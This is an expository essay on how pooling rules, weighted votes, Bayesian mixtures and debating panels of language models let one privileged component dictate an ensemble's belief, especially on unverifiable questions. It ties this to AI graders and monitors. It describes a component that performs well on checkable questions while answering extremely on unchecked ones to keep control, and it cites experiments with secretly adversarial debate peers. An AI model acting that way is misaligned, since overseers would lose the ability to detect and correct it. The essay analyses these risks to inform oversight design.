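# Whether one privileged component can dictate what an ensemble believes

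## What it means for one component to dictate a belief

Opinion pooling is the study of how to combine several people's probabilities for the same event into a single probability. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the examples of a climate panel reporting to a government, a jury that must agree on the facts of a case, and a statistician who wants to combine several colleagues' starting distributions into one. Similarly, a Bayesian mixture averages over rival hypotheses, a prediction market turns many traders' bets into a price, and a mixture-of-experts network blends the outputs of several sub-networks.

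A component is any model, hypothesis, trader, voter or expert that supplies an answer. The aggregator is the rule or system that combines these answers into one belief, which here means a probability between 0 and 1. A component's weight is its share of influence over that belief. Depending on the system, the weight may be a probability, a sum of money, a number of votes or a value that a network computes. A component is privileged if its weight is far larger than the others' weights, or if its judgment determines the others' scores.

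### Five forecasters and two questions

Suppose a weather service employs five forecasters. The senior one holds 80% of the weight and the other four hold 5% each. The service asks each for the probability of rain at the local airport tomorrow. The senior forecaster says 0.9, and her colleagues say 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.25. The service takes the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. The airport stays dry. Everyone can see that the senior forecaster was badly wrong, and a service that tracks accuracy will cut her weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, would cut it to about 0.35.

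Now the service asks whether rain fell on the site of the runway on one particular afternoon twelve thousand years ago. Nobody recorded it, and sediment cores can't show the weather on a single afternoon. If the five forecasters give the same numbers as before, the service again believes 0.77, but this time no evidence will ever count against the senior forecaster's 0.9. Her weight may still change with her record on tomorrow's weather, but her answer about the ancient afternoon doesn't affect that record. If she had said 0.1 instead, the service would have believed 0.13.

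The central question is whether a component with outsized weight can fix the combined belief on questions like the one about the ancient afternoon, and whether that depends on how the aggregator combines the components' beliefs. This matters for training and overseeing AI systems. A developer may score a model's answers with several graders or average the alarms of several monitors, and the model itself may route each input to a few of its many experts. People can check some of the resulting answers, but not those about matters such as how a model would act in a situation that nobody has staged. On those questions, a component with an excellent record on everything checkable could determine the ensemble's belief without its score suffering. An overseer could infer very little about whether this had happened from good results on the checkable questions.

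### Settled and unsettled questions

A question is settled if evidence arrives that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. It is unsettled if components that fit all the available evidence equally well still disagree about it. The definition requires disagreement because if five forecasters all said 0.9 about the ancient afternoon, the ensemble would say 0.9 however they were weighted.

Many questions can get evidence on only one side. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give the example "Bob will die", which is verifiable because, if it is true, we will eventually observe his death. The opposite claim, "Bob is immortal", is falsifiable because his death would disprove it. But if Bob is immortal, nothing will ever prove it, so people who bet against his immortality will never have to pay. The forum post *betting on what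 is un falsifiable and un verifiable*, an informal version of the same work, adds claims that are neither verifiable nor falsifiable, such as the claim that all men will be mortal. No number of deaths can prove this for every man who will ever live, and disproving it would require showing that some man will never die, which no finite period of observation can do.

Settling such claims provisionally, by checking a finite part of the matter and enlarging that part every day, can reward the wrong answer forever. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. The claim is false, since there is no largest number. But if we check only the numbers up to t, it comes out true, because t is at least as large as all of them. This happens for every t, so a scheme that paid out on the finite check would reward the wrong answer every day.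 They also prove that once the claims on offer include all those with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all", no computable scheme of payments converges on the truth for every one of them.

Unsettled questions come in at least three kinds. The first is undecidable sentences, which the axioms in use can neither prove nor refute. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, according to which no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* recounts, Gödel and Cohen between them showed that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot resolve it. A reasoner whose only evidence is a stream of ZFC theorems will therefore never get an answer. Someone who adopts further axioms may get one, which is why undecidability is defined relative to the axioms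 in use.

There are also outcomes nobody can observe, such as the ancient rain. *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable* gives a less remote example, the question "Is Bob responsible for the murder?" An investigation will produce a finding, but the question seems to be about something other than that finding. The post also points out that people care about Bob's guilt partly because it correlates with things they can observe, such as whether the murder rate would fall if he went to jail. This narrows the category, but it doesn't settle cases where two components agree about the murder rate, the fingerprints and everything else anyone could check, and still disagree about Bob.

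The last kind consists of inputs unlike any training data. Two image classifiers may agree on every photograph in their training and test sets but disagree about a sonar scan, a type of image that neither set contained. The available evidence favours neither classifier, but one person who knows the correct label could quickly settle the disagreement.

An unsettled question may stay unsettled forever or be settled later. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, was unsettled for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines long, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. A forecaster who gave the hypothesis a probability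 of 0.1 could not be penalized on 19 November but faced a heavy loss on the 21st. Control over a belief of this sort ends when the question is settled, but nobody knows in advance when that will be, and a proof does not undo the decisions people made in the meantime.

### The linear pool and its bound

The weighted arithmetic average that the weather service used is the linear pool. Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, gave it an early formal treatment, and Dietrich and List suggest that the idea may go back to Laplace. Write p1 for the probability that the component of interest gives, w for its weight, and q for the weighted average of everybody else's probabilities, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The combined belief P is then

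P = w·p1 + (1 − w)·q.

Since q is an average of probabilities, it lies between 0 and 1. Putting q = 0 gives the lowest value that P can take and q = 1 gives the highest, so that

w·p1 ≤ P ≤ w·p1 + (1 − w).

The other components reach the ends of this interval by all answering 0 or all answering 1. The interval's width is 1 − w, regardless of p1.

| Weight w | Component's answer p1 | Lowest possible P | Highest possible P |
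|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the senior forecaster is certain of rain, the service's belief in rain is at least 0.8, even when all four of her colleagues are certain that it will stay dry. A component with a weight of 0.2 can guarantee only a P of at least 0.2 by being certain. But it can keep P at or below 0.8 by answering 0, so if an organisation acts only when P is above 0.9, that component can block any action by itself, although it can't force one.

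The derivation doesn't depend on evidence, so the bound holds for both tomorrow's rain and the ancient afternoon. The two cases differ only in what happens to w afterwards. The bound does depend on the pooling rule. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average of the components' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. Under this rule, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, any component with positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero.

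### Nudging, holding and fixing

Any component with positive weight can influence the belief. If it changes its answer, P moves by w times the change. A forecaster with 5% of the weight can therefore shift the service's probability by at most 0.05. With fewer components, the shift can be large. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), imagine three epidemiologists who give probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 that the world will be rid of polio by 2030. With equal weights, the pool is 0.5. The third could move it as low as about 0.27 or as high as 0.6 by changing her own answer, but the result still depends on the other two answers.

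Holding is a stronger power, because the component keeps P within a range whatever the others answer. A component dictates a belief when it holds P at or near a chosen value. It can do this to different degrees. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps P within an interval 0.2 wide, and one with a weight of 0.99 keeps it within an interval 0.01 wide.

A component that answers without seeing the other answers can fix P exactly only if w = 1, the case for which the literature reserves the word "dictatorial". Elkin and Pettigrew adapt a non-dictatorship requirement from the economist Kenneth Arrow, under which no individual's probabilities may equal the pool's in every possible case. The senior forecaster is not a dictator by that test, because her colleagues always move the pool a little. The test seems too strict to be of much use here, because it misses the problem with a service that will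 give rain a probability of at least 0.8 on one person's word.

A component has much more power if it sees the other answers before giving its own, so its power depends on the order of answering as well as on its weight. To bring P to a target t, it solves the pooling formula for its own answer, p1 = (t − (1 − w)·q)/w. This is a valid probability for every possible q exactly when t lies between 1 − w and w. With a weight of 0.8, the senior forecaster can therefore bring the service's forecast to any value from 0.2 to 0.8, whatever her colleagues say. If she wants 0.6, she answers 0.6875 when her colleagues average 0.25, and 0.5 when they are all certain of rain. A component with less than half the weight cannot guarantee any target, even if it answers last.

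Privileging one component is not in itself a fault. Elkin and Pettigrew defend dictatorship in the case of an intelligence chief who starts from the same prior as her officers and has read every report, while each officer has read only some. Their defence depends on the chief's extra evidence. On an unsettled question, the dominant component has no such advantage over its rivals, so the defence does not apply where that component would have the most influence.

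### Where privilege comes from

The senior forecaster could have come by her 80% in several ways, and they differ in how far later evidence can correct them.

The simplest way for one component to dictate an ensemble's belief is for someone to give it most of the Bayesian prior weight, the probability that a component carries before any evidence comes in. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Prior Distribution is Fine* describes a teaching exercise in which four forecasters predict whether the teacher's next pancake will contain bacon. The teacher gave each a prior weight of one quarter, but could have given one of them 0.8.

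A forecaster could also earn her weight by being accurate. After eight pancakes, three of them with bacon, two of the four forecasters had predicted relatively poorly, so their posterior weights (the weights after the evidence) were lower than those of the other two. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) propose reading pooling weights in general as a measure of predictive success. This is hard to fault on settled questions, but the weight a forecaster earns by predicting tomorrow's rain also counts in full when the question is about an ancient afternoon.

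A single linear pool cannot give the senior forecaster 80% of the weight on the airport and less on prehistory because, as Dietrich and List explain, the probabilities may not add up to 1 if weights vary from event to event. Suppose a day must be rainy, snowy or dry, the senior forecaster is certain of rain, and a colleague is certain of snow. If she gets a weight of 0.8 on rain and he gets 0.8 on snow, based on their expertise, the pool assigns 0.8 to both outcomes, a total of 1.6. A designer can still run separate pools for separate subjects, but their results may contradict each other wherever a question in one pool bears on a question in the other.

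In a mixture-of-experts network, a learned gate, also called a router, chooses the experts for each input and sets their weights. The gate is trained along with the experts, so no person assigns the weights, and w changes from one input to the next. An expert with a tiny average weight may get nearly all of the weight on one narrow type of input. When an input is unlike any training data, the gate's choice of expert is as untested as the expert's answer.

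The remaining source of privilege, authority to declare the outcome, requires no weight. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices on logical sentences from which no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit. In the market that produces these prices, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe it, a sentence pays off when a formal theorem prover proves it. The prover holds no money and makes no forecasts, yet its output determines which traders grow rich and so whose opinions move later prices. They remark that real prediction markets on open-ended questions often end up forecasting whether someone will prove a claim rather than whether it is true. Likewise, in Bob's case, if the market pays according to the investigators' report, a trader who wants to make money has to forecast what the investigators will report. Such a declarer has w = 0 in the linear pool's formula, so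 the bound allows P to be anything from 0 to 1, and an auditor who read only the weights would conclude that the declarer had no influence.

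## How votes and averages turn weight into power

Weights can mislead an auditor even when every component has some, because the combining rule determines how much power a given share brings. In the linear pool, power grows smoothly with weight. A forecaster with 50% of the weight can confine the pooled probability to an interval 0.5 wide, and with 51% she can confine it to one 0.49 wide. In a majority vote, the same extra point can let a voter who needed an ally decide the outcome alone.

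### Weighted votes

In a weighted majority vote, each component casts a fixed number of votes for or against a claim, and the aggregator accepts the claim if the votes in favour reach a quota. A component is a dictator if the result always matches its own vote.

Suppose three components have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the quota is 51. The first can pass a claim with either of the others. The second and third can't pass one without the first, since they have only 50 votes between them. The component with 49 votes therefore has as much power as the component with 1.

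The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting how often each voter is critical, meaning that a group able to pass a claim could no longer do so if that voter left. Here the first component can pass a claim with either or both of the others, which makes three groups. Both members of each pair are critical, but only the first component is critical in the group of three. The first component is therefore critical in three of the five cases and the others in one each, so the index is 60%, 20% and 20%. The first component isn't a dictator, because it can block any claim but can't pass one alone.

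If the weights are instead 51, 25 and 24, the first component meets the quota by itself and the index becomes 100%, 0 and 0. The second component has no power despite holding a quarter of the votes. The weather service's senior forecaster, with 80% of the weight, would also be a dictator if the service took a weighted vote on yes-or-no forecasts. Her colleagues can move the linear pool within an interval 0.2 wide, but they could never change the result of a vote about the ancient afternoon.

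The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. This is a poor model of forecasting tomorrow's rain, because the evidence leads competent forecasters to similar answers. It may be more accurate for an unsettled question on which the other voters have no evidence, and there a fairly small bloc of votes has a lot of power. Suppose one component has 10 votes, 91 others have 1 each, and the quota is 51. If the 91 toss coins, the large component decides the result whenever between 41 and 50 of them vote yes, which happens about 70% of the time. A component with a single vote decides it about 5% of the time. But if the 91 share a bias and nearly all vote the same way, the large component hardly ever decides the result.

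### Averaging log-odds

The logarithmic pool, the rescaled geometric average, has a simpler form when the question is yes-or-no. The rescaling factor is the same for "yes" and "no", so it cancels when we divide P by 1 − P, and taking logarithms gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w1·ln(p1/(1 − p1)) + … + wn·ln(pn/(1 − pn)).

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The pool's log-odds are the weighted average of the components' log-odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. Log-odds have no upper limit, so one component's log-odds can be large enough to outweigh the rest.

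If four of five equally weighted components output 0.5 and the fifth outputs 1 minus one in a billion, the log-odds are 0 for each of the four and about 20.7 for the fifth. The logarithmic pool averages these to 20.7/5 = 4.1, which converts back to a combined belief of about 0.98. The linear pool averages the probabilities instead and gives (4 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.6. The other four components would each have to output about 0.006 to bring the logarithmic pool back to 0.5.

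Answering last gives a component far more power in the logarithmic pool than in the linear pool, where a component with less than half the weight cannot guarantee any target. In the logarithmic pool, a component with any positive weight can bring P to any value strictly between 0 and 1, provided it sees the other answers first and its own answer can be arbitrarily extreme. A forecaster with 5% of the weight who wants a pool of 0.9 when everyone else says 0.5 has to claim odds of about 10^19 to 1. Double-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, which would make the pooled probability 1 as well.

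If a component gives a probability of 1 minus one in a billion and turns out to be wrong, Bayes' rule divides its weight by about five hundred million relative to components that gave 0.5. But it loses no weight while the question remains unsettled. A component that gave careful answers to questions that can be checked and extreme answers to all others would therefore keep its weight and control the pool on the questions that can't be checked.

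In the limiting case, any component in this pool can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because a geometric average multiplies the probabilities and a single zero makes the whole product zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* treats this as an advantage, since every member can rule out an outcome it finds intolerable, and counts the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool. But if one component is certain of rain and another is certain of a dry day, both products are zero and the pool is undefined.

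Whoever draws up the list of outcomes also has influence. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both put the chance of no rain at 1/2 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the options are "rain" and "no rain", the logarithmic pool gives "no rain" 1/2. If they are "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", it gives "no rain" about 0.51. Sharper disagreement makes the effect much larger. If one person gives heavy rain 0.49 and light rain 0.01, and the other gives the reverse, the pool gives "no rain" 0.78, although neither person put it above 0.5.

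The weighted median lines up the answers from lowest to highest and takes the one at which the running total of weight passes one half. How far an answer lies from the others makes no difference, so a component that answers 1 minus one in a billion has no more influence than one that answers 0.6. But a component with more than half the weight always supplies the median, so its answer becomes the combined belief.

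| Rule | Five equal components: four at 0.5, one at 1 minus one in a billion | Weather service: 80% of the weight at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Weighted median | 0.5 | 0.9 |

### Fair-looking conditions that force a dictator

For several short lists of reasonable conditions that a designer might impose to avoid these troubles, the only rule that meets every condition on the list is to copy one component and ignore the rest.

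Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, proved a theorem of this kind. They consider rules that work for every possible set of answers and impose three conditions:

- If every component gives a proposition probability zero, so does the group.
- The group's probability for an outcome depends only on the components' probabilities for that outcome.
- If every component treats two propositions as independent, so does the group. (Two propositions are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities.)

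With three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the first two conditions already force a linear pool. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) shows this by moving probability from one outcome to another while a third stays fixed. The pooled value of a sum must then equal the sum of the pooled values, and only weighted averages have that property.

The third condition then eliminates every linear pool but the dictatorial ones, and the proof takes a few lines. Pick a component with positive weight w, say the senior forecaster, and let a day be rainy, snowy or dry. She gives these outcomes 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and everybody else gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Consider the propositions "rain or snow" and "snow or dry", which are both true only if it snows. For her they have probabilities 1/2 and 1, for the others 1 and 1/2, and all agree that snow has probability 1/2. So everyone treats the two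 propositions as independent. The linear pool gives them 1 − w/2 and 1/2 + w/2, and gives snow 1/2. Independence therefore requires

(1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2,

which simplifies to w(1 − w) = 0. Since w is positive, it must be 1.

The problem doesn't depend on the certainties in this example, since Lehrer and Wagner reach the same equation with a four-outcome version in which nobody answers 0 or 1. The logarithmic pool doesn't avoid the problem either. Elkin and Pettigrew note that no non-dictatorial rule in its family preserves independence.

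Lehrer and Wagner themselves reject the third condition. Someone who sets odds on a horse race may find that "a or b wins" and "b or c wins" come out independent, but this is an accident of the numbers that nobody would care to preserve. They allow that independence matters in other cases, such as repeated trials. Even there, a group that is unsure which of its members to believe has good reason to give up independence. With w = 0.8, the pool's probability for "snow or dry" is 0.9, but it falls to 0.83 when the group learns that the day was wet. Her colleagues had been certain of a wet day, so the group now has reason to give them more weight, and they think "snow or dry" less likely than she does.

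A second theorem concerns learning. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the requirement that a group reach the same belief whether its members update on new evidence and then pool, or pool first and then update the result. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights guarantees this only if it is dictatorial. The logarithmic pool meets the requirement but allows vetoes. The other option is to let the weights change as evidence arrives, as Bayes' rule changed the senior forecaster's weight after the dry day.

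Dictatorship arises more easily when components give verdicts instead of probabilities. Suppose three models label claims in the case against Bob as true or false. The first labels it true that he fired the gun and that the shot was fatal, so it also labels it true that he killed the victim. The second labels only the first premise true and the third only the second, so both label the conclusion false. Each premise then has majority support, but the conclusion that follows from them does not. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule treating all voters alike and all propositions alike can always turn consistent individual judgments on such connected claims into complete and consistent group judgments. List and Franz Dietrich later showed that, for many sets of connected propositions, a rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimity and decides each proposition only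 from the votes on it.

Wagner's tutorial connects this with probabilities. Suppose a panel of graders must give probabilities in tenths, and the combined probabilities must also be in tenths. With three or more outcomes, any rule that pools each outcome separately and preserves unanimous zeros is then a dictatorship. Averaging and rounding fails because the results may not sum to one. If one grader gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and another gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the averages are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. Rounding halves up gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which sum to 1.1. Yes-or-no verdicts are the extreme case, in which the only allowed values are 0 and 1. The panel can avoid dictatorship if its combined answer may take values that the graders can't give, such as 0.15.

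Each of the other escapes gives up one of the conditions. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) drops the requirement that the group's view of each claim depend only on its members' views of that claim. Its premise-based approach pools opinions on certain basic claims and derives the rest. In Bob's case, the group would vote on the gun and the shot and conclude that he did it, although two of its three members disagree. A direct vote on the conclusion would clear him, so whoever decides which claims count as premises can decide the verdict without voting.

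Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, drops the requirement for one rule that works for every possible set of answers, and looks for ways to preserve only the independence that matters in the case at hand. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider letting the group hold a range of probabilities instead of one number. For the weather service, the range would be 0.1 to 0.9. No single forecaster could then determine the service's belief, but the service might not be able to decide whether to close the runway.

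These theorems constrain the designer, who may have to choose between consistency and letting more than one component influence the result. They don't imply that an ordinary ensemble will drift towards a dictator. They hold for both settled and unsettled questions, since most of them don't involve evidence.

### When one voter should overrule the rest

Copying one component is sometimes the best rule. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) consider a decision maker who consults several experts to choose between two options and wants to maximize expected payoff. The experts err independently, and each is right with a known probability p that doesn't depend on which option is correct.

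A yes vote from an expert with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote that gives each expert a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)) and adds terms for the decision maker's prior odds and any difference in stakes between the two sides. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the result to inputs other than votes, including degrees of belief.

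An expert with accuracy 0.95 gets a weight of ln(19) = 2.94. Three experts with accuracy 0.7 get 0.85 each, or 2.54 together. If the two options are equally likely beforehand and matter equally, the first expert should overrule the other three even when they all disagree with her. She is then a dictator, because her vote always decides the outcome, and the group is right 95% of the time. An equal vote among the four, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right only about 86% of the time. Adding another expert with accuracy 0.7 would end the dictatorship, because the four less accurate experts would have a combined weight of 3.39 and could outvote her.

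The rule's output doesn't show how close some of its decisions are. When all three colleagues oppose the better expert, the odds that she is right are only about 3 to 2, so an aggregator that reports her verdict without the odds makes a 60% belief look like a firm answer. The decision maker's prior can also dictate the result. Someone who is more than about 99.6% sure beforehand should ignore all four of the original experts.

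The formula requires p, which nobody can measure for an unsettled question, so in practice the aggregator uses each expert's accuracy on settled questions. Suppose the accuracy of the 0.95 expert falls to 0.6 on unsettled questions, while the other three stay at 0.7. Her proper weight is then 0.41, but the aggregator still gives her 2.94 and follows her every time. It will be right 60% of the time, while a majority of the other three would be right 78% of the time. Her weight is never corrected, because her errors on unsettled questions never enter her record.

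There are reasons to expect such a fall in some cases. A language model may do well on checkable questions because its training data included similar ones with their answers. Training also corrects a model's errors only where somebody can recognise them. However, risk analysts who weight human experts by their scores on test questions have found that good performance persists on new questions from the same field, which is some reason to trust a record beyond the questions that produced it. The analysts could confirm this only on questions with known answers, so their finding doesn't cover questions without them, which matter most here.

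The assumption that judges err independently can fail even on questions with settled answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of language models as judges. On MNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, weighting each judge by its accuracy gave 72.2% correct answers, only 0.2 points more than a simple majority vote. The panel was still about 22 points short of what independent judges would have achieved. Judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, so mixing vendors would have helped little. Judges that make the same mistakes together act much like one privileged component, even if each has a modest weight.

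*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same log-odds weights for ensembles of language models and shows that a simple majority vote is best when all models are equally accurate. This result supports an equal vote among copies of one model, provided their errors are independent.

### Panels of language models

In the models so far, components answer and a rule combines their answers. Language models on a panel often read each other's answers before the rule combines them, so a component can gain influence by persuasion as well as by weight.

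*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one better-informed member moves a team. Four models discussed each task for four rounds, and the researchers took a majority vote of their final answers. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one member had the official reasoning about every item. The team's error was 56% larger than that member's. The gap was about the same, at 59%, when the researchers told the team who the expert was. In a similar task about survival on the moon, the figures were 79% and 82%.

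The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because non-experts tended to propose a position halfway between the expert's view and their own. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams fell further behind. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, since a member instructed to push the worst possible ranking did little damage. These teams behaved more like a linear pool with nearly equal weights than like a vote with a dictator.

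The result was different on standard benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best single model scored 78%. Teams scored 76%, and 83% when the researchers told them which member was strongest on each question, so naming an expert did improve the group's performance. Pappu and colleagues report shortfalls of 6% to 41% on the benchmarks, but they measure these against an ideal selector that picks the right member for every question, a much harder standard than the best single model.

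Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one model sole authority to decide after reading the opinions of five peers. Between none and five of those peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The peers had no formal weight. For most of the deciding models, one or two misleading peers made little difference, but three caused accuracy to collapse. With five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. An auditor who looked only at who had the final say would therefore have missed the power the peers held. More capable peers and longer arguments did more damage. The models in the main experiments are old, but a reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

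What the members know about each other also matters. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions, 700 of which have no reference answer. As a control, the same agents reconsidered the questions for the same number of rounds without seeing any peers. In all three models tested, a description of a peer's track record swayed answers more than a description of its professional status. Relying on a track record is sensible for questions like those in the record. For other questions, it has the same weakness as the log-odds weights, because a reputation from settled questions gains influence over unsettled ones.

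Much of this influence takes effect before the agent has reasoned about what it read. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the agents that later changed their minds, 65% of those running on Qwen3.5-9B already gave their eventual answer at that point, compared with 22% in the control. Debate also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points and left the three agents with the equivalent of roughly one independent opinion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. An overseer who treats disagreement as a warning sign would have to record the answers before the debate starts.

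Stated confidence is no better as a basis for weights. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents' reported confidence rose during deliberation by 5.5 points when the final answer was correct and by 10.5 when it was wrong. Groups that got the answer wrong finished at nearly 90% confidence. In a logarithmic pool, that extra confidence would directly increase the agents' influence.

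Strong models resist a majority better than weak ones, though still not very well. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong consensus 34% of the time and those on GPT-5 mini 30%, but agents on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time.

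The evidence is mixed on whether members yield more when a question is unsettled. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that each model conformed most on the hardest tasks, which suggests that a dominant member would have the most influence where the others know least. But those tasks had right answers, so a peer's opinion was some evidence of what they were. On 50 opinion survey questions, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that members switched options in only about 5% of turns and kept their first choice throughout the debate in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The paper's explanation is that members with the same prompt and knowledge seldom tell each other anything new. If that holds for unsettled questions generally, debate will change members' answers little, and the outcome will depend mostly on the weights and the combining rule.

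## Bayesian mixtures and the weights that evidence leaves untouched

A Bayesian mixture is a linear pool in which each new piece of evidence changes the weights by a fixed formula. The formula shows which of a component's advantages no amount of evidence can remove.

### How a mixture updates

Every component of a Bayesian mixture gives a probability to the evidence as well as to the claim in question. Let component i have prior weight wi, which the mixture treats as the probability that i describes the world correctly. Let Pi(E) be the probability that i gave to the evidence E before E arrived. The probability that i is right and that E occurs is then wi·Pi(E), and adding up these products over all components gives the mixture's probability for E. Once E has occurred, component i's posterior weight is its share of that total:

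new wi = wi·Pi(E) / (w1·P1(E) + … + wn·Pn(E)).

The denominator is the same for every component, so a component's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the evidence.

In *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*, Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) give an example based on a small trial of a drug for a form of spinal arthritis. The aim is to estimate how often patients on placebo improve. One component, with a prior weight of 0.75, is based on eight earlier trials and predicts that about a quarter of the patients will improve. The other, with a weight of 0.25, treats all improvement rates as equally likely. If four of six placebo patients improved, a result with probability 0.043 under the first component and 0.143 under the second, the weights would become 0.475 and 0.525. Six patients would therefore be enough to remove the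 first component's majority. In the real trial only one of the six improved, which would have raised the first component's weight to about 0.88.

The same paper shows that a designer's doubts about a single mixture's weights don't change the result. Someone who thinks a component is equally likely to deserve a weight of 0.8 or 1 gets the same beliefs as someone who gives it 0.9, because only the average weight matters.

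### Ratios that evidence cannot move

Dividing one component's posterior weight by another's cancels the denominator:

new wA / new wB = (wA/wB) × (PA(E)/PB(E)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that the evidence affects this comparison only through the second factor, the likelihood ratio. For the weather service's senior forecaster, the dry day multiplied her odds of 4 to 1 by 0.1/0.75, which lowered her weight from 0.8 to 0.35.

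If A and B gave the evidence the same probability, the second factor is 1 and the ratio of their weights doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats preserving such ratios as the essence of Bayesian updating. Someone who is twice as confident in one possibility as in another should remain so after learning something that is true in both. This is hard to fault, since such evidence gives no reason to shift belief from one to the other. But it also means that if the evidence never distinguishes A from B, whichever started with more weight keeps its advantage permanently.

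Suppose component A has a weight of 0.9 and gives a probability of 0.99 to the claim that it rained on the ancient afternoon, while the rest give it 0.2. The mixture gives the claim 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.911. If A and the rest make the same forecasts for every observation, and their probabilities for the claim stay fixed, the mixture will still give it 0.911 after a million observations.

Now suppose A is slightly worse at forecasting. Each day, it gives the actual outcome a probability 1% lower than the rest do, so each observation multiplies A's odds by 0.99.

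| Observations | A's odds against the rest | A's weight | Mixture's probability for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.911 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 219 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.20 |

A loses control of the belief about the ancient afternoon even though nobody has learned anything about that afternoon. A steady difference of this kind overcomes even an extreme prior fairly quickly, because the number of observations required grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. If A had started with odds of a billion to one in its favor, about 2,060 observations would have brought it level with the rest. Only a prior weight of exactly 1 is immune, because the rest then start at zero and no evidence can raise them.

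However, A's odds keep falling only while it predicts worse than the rest. If A assigns 10% less probability than the rest to each of the first ten observations and then predicts as well as they do, its odds fall from 9 to 3.1 and stay there. From then on, the mixture gives the claim a probability of about 0.80.

A can also gain weight without outperforming every rival. Suppose A has a weight of 0.45, B has 0.05 and C has 0.5, and B and C both give the claim 0.2. The mixture then gives the claim 0.56. If C forecasts the weather so badly that it loses almost all its weight, A and B gain that weight in proportion to their own. They end up with 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture's probability for ancient rain rises to 0.911. B forecasts as well as A, but its weight remains a ninth of A's because it started at that ratio.

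### Parameters that the data cannot identify

This problem also arises with parameters, the unknown numbers in a statistical model. Each possible value of a parameter works like a component with its own prior weight. If several values give every possible data set the same probability, the data can't separate them, and statisticians call the parameter non-identified.

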